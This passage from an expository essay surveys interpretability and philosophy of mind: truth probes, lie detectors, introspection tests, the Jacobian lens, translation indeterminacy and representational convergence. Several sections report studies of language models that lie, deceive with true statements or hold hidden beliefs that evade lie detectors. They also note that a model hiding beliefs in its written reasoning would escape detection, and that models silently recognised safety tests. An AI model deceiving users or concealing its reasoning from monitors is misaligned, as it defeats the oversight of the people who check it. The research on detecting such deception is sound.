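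Current methods solve parts of the problem. Each Othello probe tests for a proposition, such as that there is a black disc on E4, but researchers have to choose the proposition in advance. Chalmers describes a more flexible method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024). One probe finds names in a network's activity, another finds countries, and a third, the *binding probe*, determines which name goes with which country. The result is a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which is a triple in a different notation. The binding probe has a similar function to the Tensor Brain's dynamic context layer. The method is limited to a few kinds of statement, and it doesn't obviously apply to goals.

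Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody expected, but they are unlikely to have a separate feature for every proposition. Chalmers suggests combining them with binding probes. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but it can be incomplete or give false reasons for an answer.

One objection to this project is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that researchers can look for *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature and has something like a goal, whether or not it has beliefs or desires.

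The Twin Earth argument raises another objection. If content depends on surroundings and history, even complete knowledge of a network's computations won't reveal everything its states are about. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment when they are available and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Such descriptions are often enough to predict behaviour, but if two agents were alike inside and had learned "Sparky" from different dogs, logs based on these descriptions would be identical.

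## Can what a model treats as true be told apart from what it says?

Suppose a vet's chatbot tells a customer, "Jack owns Sparky." The question for world semantics is whether the sentence is true, for mental semantics whether the chatbot internally treats it as true, and for linguistic semantics whether the chatbot asserts it. "Treats as true" here means only that some internal state shapes the chatbot's answers as if the sentence were true, so the phrase doesn't presuppose a mind. Someone who thinks a model's outputs are meaningless will deny that the chatbot asserts anything, but can still ask about its internal state.

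What is true, what a chatbot treats as true, and what it says can differ, just as they can for a person who hasn't heard that Jack sold the dog or who lies about the sale.

| Is "Jack owns Sparky" true? | How does the chatbot treat it? | If the chatbot asserts it | If the chatbot denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | As true | Honest and correct | Lie |
| Yes | As false | Lucky falsehood | Honest error |
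| No | As true | Honest error | Lucky falsehood |
| No | As false | Lie | Honest and correct |

An attempted lie can turn out to be true. For example, the chatbot might wrongly treat Mary as the dog's owner and try to mislead the customer by naming Jack, who does own the dog. The sale papers would show that the answer was correct, but not that the chatbot meant it to be wrong.

Real cases can be more complicated. The chatbot may have no view about Sparky and just produce a likely answer. It may be writing a villain's lines in a play, which isn't lying because nobody is meant to believe them. It may also mislead the customer with a true sentence, such as "Jack bought Sparky as a puppy", to hide the later sale. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive without saying anything false.

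Researchers who test lie detectors need a definition they can apply to thousands of replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition is practical, but it uses the model's usual answer as a substitute for what the model treats as true. It also excludes attempts to deceive that happen to produce a correct answer, and lies the model wasn't instructed to tell.

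### Searching for truth without an answer key

A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained on ratings may produce errors that raters can't detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore searched models' activations for what the models treat as true, without using the models' answers or labels showing which answers were right.

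Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻), and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activations from the first and the average "No" activations from the second, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the last word. They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising the average of this loss over all questions:

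L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
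| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers. The method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten collections of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with the right answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

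The model seems to represent the right answers even when it gives wrong ones. Burns and colleagues add that it behaved much the same when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the extra text may have confused it rather than led it to imitate mistakes. They didn't test the method on lies.

### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides truth minimize the loss. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to every other question. It would give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for animal questions and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be 0, the lowest possible value, even though the probe's answers don't depend on what is true.

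A linear probe can find such a feature only if the network encodes it in a suitable form, so the proof alone doesn't show that this happens in practice. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, and the probe tended to predict her opinion instead of the right answer. They concluded from their experiments that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations before subtracting averages to reduce this problem. That may remove distractions like Alice's opinion, but it can't guarantee that the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge.

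Probes trained with the right answers had a different weakness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that used labelled statements, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, a probe trained on statements without the word "not" could fail on statements containing it, whereas a probe that detected truth should work on both.

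Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that these methods would probably fail even if language models had beliefs. Truth is usually correlated with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, but most people also believe it and most reference books confirm it. A probe trained on such examples could fit them just as well by detecting one of these other properties instead of truth.

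### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to these objections in *The Geometry of Truth* with simpler data. They used short statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and included negated versions.

They began by looking for where a model might store a statement's truth. They showed it a few statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the last statement was about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement had a large effect on whether the model answered TRUE, as did replacing those at the city's name and just before the answer.

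At that location they computed a *truth direction*, the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If a network had two units whose average activations were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the direction from false to true would be (2, −1). Adding it to the false average gives the true average, so the same direction can serve as both a probe and an intervention.

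Probes trained on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. Text probability can't explain this accuracy, because true negated statements tended to be less probable than false ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

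Marks and Tegmark scored their interventions on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, they tested a direction learned from city statements and their negations on statements about Spanish words. Adding it to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones scored 0.97. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text with no factual claims still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same two tests. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones, so part of the effect may come from probability.

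Garg rechecked the probes against a classifier that used only the wording. When trained on city statements and tested on negated Spanish ones, that classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. But the probes failed when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The 13-billion-weight model's probe scored 0.07, getting nearly everything backwards, as a probe would if it had learned to associate truth with a large first number. The 70-billion-weight model's probe scored 0.55.

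Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that tests using undisputed statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". A better test would use popular misconceptions that a model has learned to reject, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

### Do the directions hold elsewhere?

Later results conflict with this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on three small models and found that a probe trained for one task usually failed on others. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. "Orthogonal" is a slight overstatement, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, but the probes' failures on other tasks are harder to dismiss.

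*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more encouraging. Probes trained on simple facts also worked on exam questions, and in one model they generally did better on those questions than probes trained on the exam itself. They could also detect whether a statement agreed with information in the prompt. This is useful, but the information in a prompt may be false. If a model relies on an outdated register of dogs, its answer can match the register and still name the wrong owner.

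Part of the disagreement depends on which layer researchers examine. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer on. The same probes mislabelled almost all negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. The early layers may represent something like "these two things go together", which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. If so, Levinstein and Herrmann's failures and Marks and Tegmark's successes could both be genuine.

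### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later set out what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees:

- *Accuracy*: where we expect the model to know the answer, the state should usually be right.
- *Coherence*: the model shouldn't treat both a statement and its negation as true, or consider "Sparky is a black dog" more probable than "Sparky is a dog".
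- *Uniformity*: the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects.
- *Use*: the state should affect what the model does.

Each requirement is too weak by itself. A probe can be accurate because it detects something that correlates with truth, and the probe that only checks for animals is perfectly coherent about negation. Uniformity matters partly because, if the model represents truth the same way everywhere, researchers can identify that state using questions they can answer and then look for it on questions they can't.

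Marks and Tegmark's directions have good accuracy on simple facts, and there is some evidence that models use them. It is doubtful that they work uniformly outside such facts, and researchers have tested their coherence on only a few logical relations. These results are enough to say that some models have internal states related to truth, but not that anyone can read off what a model treats as true on an arbitrary subject.

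Uniformity is also the most debatable of the four. On some theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in certain ways, which doesn't require a single internal code. A person might store facts about cities and facts about numbers quite differently and still believe both. If models are like this, they could have beliefs even if researchers found no general truth direction.

### Lie detectors on harder cases

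The best test of whether the two can be told apart is a model that says one thing and treats another as true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors, two of them probes. When prompts made 31 models lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. These models' written reasoning showed that they treated as true the opposite of what they told users. Every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on them.

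Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5). Cooney warns that this result is partly an artefact, because the study confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. A model that also concealed its beliefs in its written reasoning would presumably escape detection.

Asking a model directly whether it told the truth works surprisingly well. Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies it had trained them to tell. They scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best technique raised this only to 0.88. These models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when questioned, so a model with more practice might consistently deny lying.

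### One concept in several languages

For most words, researchers can check whether a model's internal state is specific to one language or shared by several. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes sentences such as "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Some features near the input and output were specific to one language, but in the middle layers the three versions shared features for smallness and for being an opposite. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym instead of an opposite in all three languages.

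This supports a distinction between the model's concepts and its words. It is less clear that the shared code is English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models whose training text had no dominant language, so these representations don't depend on one.

### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. Two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The model answers 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

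When asked how it had reached this answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1, but nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying the 1.

The explanation is wrong about the model itself, but it is not obviously a lie, because there is no evidence that the model treats it as false. The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. People also often give plausible but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision.

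Other models use unfamiliar methods too. According to the AI company Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting the result to February. It represents these numbers as positions on circles in its activations. An explanation in which the model counts through the months one by one would be easy to follow but incorrect.

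### Can a model notice a planted concept?

A model's description of its thoughts may be accurate or may only imitate human descriptions, and we can't tell which from conversation alone. To get around this, Lindsey (2025) put known concepts into models' activations and asked the models what they noticed, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Lindsey first recorded a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. He added the pattern in some trials and nothing in the control trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They almost never claimed to detect an injected thought in the control trials.

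A pattern for "bread" could make a model write "bread" without introspection, just by favouring the word, but nothing about bread should make the model report an injected thought. In the successful trials, the model reported the injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection by reading its own text. Lindsey adds that some details of these reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the question.

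Several groups have reproduced the basic effect in models with public weights, and their results make it look both more robust and more limited.

- *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in Qwen and Llama models, but the result depended heavily on the prompt. Giving Llama-70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while the same kind of document helped a Qwen model. These scores come from a different test and aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%.
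- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can often detect that something is unusual without reliably knowing what it is. They then tend to name a common, concrete concept that nobody injected.
- Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, confirmed the low rate of false alarms. Macar reports that the ability is absent in models that have only learned to predict text. It appears during later training on people's preferences and is strongest when the model speaks as its usual assistant character.

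Lederman and Mahowald's finding weakens the comparison with human introspection. Someone who notices a strange smell and wrongly calls it gas has detected something real but guessed what it was. Likewise, a model that reports an injected thought may be right that something happened but wrong about the thought's content.

### Concepts that are ready to be put into words

The planted concepts were artificial, so they don't show which of a model's ordinary states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several Claude models. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an internal state would tend to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer, they averaged the effect of small changes in the activations h on the activations of the final layer:

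J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. The lens then gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into words. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model could generally put into words, not only the next word.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the concept and not merely carrying information about it.

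Gurnee and colleagues also split the representation of each concept into a part the lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the expressible part for that of another item, the new item moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

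So most of what a concept does inside the model has little influence on what the model can say about it. An experiment with a Spanish passage shows the difference. The researchers exchanged the Spanish direction for the French one and gave the model several tasks:

| Task | Usual answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
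| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

The model continued to write Spanish while reporting that the passage was French. In such a case, its report doesn't reveal what the rest of its processing relies on. In another test, it broke lines at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens. When asked how long the line was, it brought a number into the part of its processing that it can report on and answered.

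This may help explain the mistaken account of addition. The lens showed the result of each step in a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, as 21, then 42, then 49. A model might be able to report such results without access to the method that produced each one. Nobody has tested this explanation on the earlier addition case.

### What the lens can miss

The lens can find assessments that a model's output leaves out. In some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" when the model had apparently recognised the test but its output didn't mention this, and in a model trained to write malicious code it showed "secretly" and "trick". But the lens lists single words without their relations, so it doesn't reveal the model's attitude to a whole proposition, a limitation Chalmers also found in searches for concepts. The lens may also miss concepts that need several words and behaviour so well practised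 that it bypasses the reportable part. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring it is enough to make a model safe.

They also found that training what a model would say about itself can change how it behaves. They interrupted a model during tasks and trained it to reflect on honesty, then tested it without interruption on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related directions that had appeared during training raised the score to 0.22. A developer who trains either a model's reportable states or its dispositions to speak may therefore alter the other.

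Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's own models. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. They say the report was still changing while they discussed it with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check of the method but far from replicating the full set of experiments.

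### When a model says that it feels something

A chatbot that says "I feel curious" may or may not treat that sentence as true, and the sentence may or may not be true. People describe their feelings throughout the training text, so a model would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

To test what this kind of talk depends on, Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote fluently about themselves, but their writing was much more detached and mechanical. Random disturbances of the same size had little effect. Before the removal, "thinking" was among the top ten words in the lens at 58% of the points the researchers checked, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%.

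The models' talk of experience therefore has an identifiable internal cause and isn't produced by the last layers alone. But removing the same directions also flattened the models' descriptions of other people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The directions seem to support writing about experience in general, as a novelist can for an invented character. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience, and Hugging Face concludes that the results don't show whether they do.

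A truth probe wouldn't settle the matter either, because it could at best show that a model treats "I feel curious" as true, and a model can be honestly mistaken about itself, as the addition case suggests. Researchers have also tested these probes on statements whose truth they already knew. They can count how often a model correctly reports an injected concept or the number a calculation produced because they know the right answer, but they have no such record of a model's feelings.

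A model's report of a concept it is using therefore deserves some weight, especially if changing that concept inside the model changes the report. Its account of its own method deserves less weight without an independent check. A claim to feel something, or to feel nothing, is very weak evidence because training can produce either claim.

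## Do people and AI systems share the same concepts?

A researcher who labels a network's internal state "spider" is translating it into English, and another translation might fit the same evidence. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". When the linguist later asks "gavagai?", the speaker says yes if a rabbit is in view and no if there isn't one.

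But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its undetached parts and a brief stage of its life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the word translated as "same" might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He held that no further fact would make one of them correct, a thesis known as the *indeterminacy of translation*.

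Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the linguist should look at how speakers combine words. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should accept "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white foot, since one of its parts is white. If they don't, the linguist can keep that translation only by also translating "white" oddly, for example as "part of a white animal". Each such change makes the translation manual more complicated.

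### Which facts could settle a translation?

David Lewis was more hopeful than Quine. In "Radical Interpretation", his 1974 paper on how to interpret Karl from the physical facts, he listed constraints that a good interpretation must meet:

- *Charity*: Karl mostly believes and wants what someone with his experiences ought to believe and want.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
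- *Truthfulness*: he speaks a language in which he is generally truthful.
- *Generativity*: fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: if he accepts a sentence of his language, he believes what the sentence means.

Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations of the same person met all the constraints perfectly, this would only show that philosophers had missed a constraint. Quine would presumably question whether there has to be another constraint.

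Some of these constraints suit a neural network well. Researchers can test rationalization by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Generativity favours "dog" over "undetached dog part", because the simpler translation also keeps the translations of other states simple. Charity is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what a language model ought to believe after training on text that contradicts itself, or what it ought to want. The truthfulness constraint is doubtful for a model trained to write fiction and play characters.

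Most engineers need to worry about translations that agree on the examples they tested but differ on others, not about undetached dog parts, which are present in exactly the same pictures as dogs. A state that is active for every dog in a test might stand for dogs, for dogs and wolves, or for whatever people would call a dog. Better experiments can separate these, as they separated "black" from "mine" in the Othello network. Whether the researcher then finds the right translation depends partly on whether people have a word for it.

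### The case for one shared representation

Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; here, the shadows are photographs and captions.

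One can't compare two networks unit by unit, because their units have no common order or meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network treats as similar. They give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions, and find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

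score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here *n* is the number of picture–caption pairs, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the sets of neighbours of item *i* in the two models. Suppose *k* is 2 and the item is a dog on a bench. The vision model's nearest pictures show another dog and a wolf, and the language model's nearest captions describe that other dog and an empty bench. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the item scores 0.5.

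Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and set *k* to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain. They also compared 78 vision models and found more similarity among those that could solve more tasks.

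They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where a network learns which events occur close together. The similarity between two items *a* and *b* then approaches, up to a constant,

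log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

For example, if a lead appears in 5% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with a dog, the value for lead and dog is log 4, or about 1.39. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from captions will learn the same value if each event produces exactly one photograph and one caption and neither loses any information.

Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". But where pictures and text share information, they can yield similar structure. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from which colours occur together in photographs, and another from language models trained only on text. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

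If text models organise meanings alike, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into another's without examples of the same text encoded by both. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method called vec2vec that learns to do this. For one pair of encoders, the translated vector was closest to the correct text, out of 8,192 candidates, 99% of the time. A simpler statistical method also produced vectors fairly similar to the correct ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 against 0.80 for vec2vec, but they were almost never closest to the correct text.

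This is probably the closest thing to a successful version of Quine's experiment. But both encoders had learned from human text, so we can't infer much from the result about a system with very different training. The result also only connects one set of vectors with another and, as the permutation argument showed, matching structure doesn't connect either set to the world.

### What do the similarity scores measure?

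Much of the recent debate is about how to measure similarity between networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. Networks with longer vectors get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks do too, because they have more layers to compare and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

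To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times. They then use a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

calibrated score = max[(score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), 0]

If the score is 0.30, the threshold 0.20 and the maximum 1, the calibrated score is 0.125. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between alignment and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured by comparing the whole pattern of similarities. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when alignment was measured by shared neighbours. The proposed alternative is an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on an overall geometry.

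Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that different models even pick the same neighbours when compared in detail. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model shown a car can find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means that more than 99% of the neighbours differ.

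The score remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models continued to agree on broad categories. Pairs of models that both used text, or both used images, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, which suggests that the measure doesn't simply fail when there are many items. Longer captions improved the agreement between text and images, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the earlier upward trend did not continue.

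In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that the agreement isn't only local. They link all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then count the links that two models share. Larger models share more links, even after calibration, but the agreement weakens when the links must also have similar lengths.

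Shi, Han and colleagues explain some of these conflicts in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They point out that the studies' tests differ in strength. They found that about 88% of the links that models share in You and colleagues' test join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test mostly repeats the local one. They attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the larger collection, where ten neighbours cover a much smaller distance. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, because it calibrates the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in the global measure kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

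There is good evidence that text and image models agree on broad categories, but not that they agree on finer distinctions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to, and that their similarity depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models.

Shared training data could explain much of this agreement. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement unsurprising for models that learned from overlapping parts of the internet, where people photograph and write about the same things. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, since researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. The models may therefore be converging on how people describe the world rather than on the world itself. This is a serious objection to the Platonic hypothesis, but a weaker one to the claim that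 models share our concepts, because children also learn many concepts from other people's words. The objection matters most for predicting what a system trained on other kinds of data would learn.

Direct comparisons also find that people and AI systems broadly agree but differ in detail. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models sort words into much the same categories as people do, but are worse at capturing how typical each member is (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). In vision, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. People called them cats, but the image classifiers of the time mostly called them elephants. The classifiers' categories had looked much like ours on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture go together. Some larger vision models now rely far more on shape.

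### Concepts that must translate

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, offers a reason to expect shared concepts even without shared training data. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world's structure makes certain summaries useful, so many kinds of mind will use them. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure.

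Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. They call a latent Λ *natural* over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
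- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either part is enough by itself to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. We can measure the temperature in either region, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in the other. Sparky's colour is redundant across two clear photographs of him because either one shows it. But it doesn't mediate between them, since both photographs also show his size and breed.

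Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy means that Alice's latent is part of what they have in common. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure hers is a function of his only if it can be worked out from either one alone.

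The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often. From either batch, one can nearly always tell the majority side of the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the majority side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

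The theorem partly answers Quine, since it identifies cases where two agents with the same predictions can't have unrelated concepts. But it guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the relevant information, not that Bob uses it or that Alice could easily extract it. For example, if Bob's latent is a list of every molecule's position and speed, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have thought about temperature.

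It is also unclear how many everyday concepts qualify. Sparky's sale papers and the neighbours' opinions usually match on who owns him, so information about his owner is roughly redundant across the two. But if Jack sells Sparky to Mary without telling the neighbours, the papers will name Mary while the neighbours still name Jack. The redundancy fails in such disputes, which is when ownership matters most.

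### Chess ideas that people lacked

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Earlier research found that its network still represents some human chess concepts. It can't have copied them from people, but the shared rules of chess can presumably explain the overlap.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's activity that separated the chosen line from the others and involved as few units as possible.

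This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

1. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. To test whether a concept was new, they recorded the network's activity for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better. This removed a further 27.1% of those that remained.

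Training on a concept's own positions helped the earlier version of AlphaZero more than training on random positions did, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. The test for novelty is less direct because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, not what the players were thinking, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

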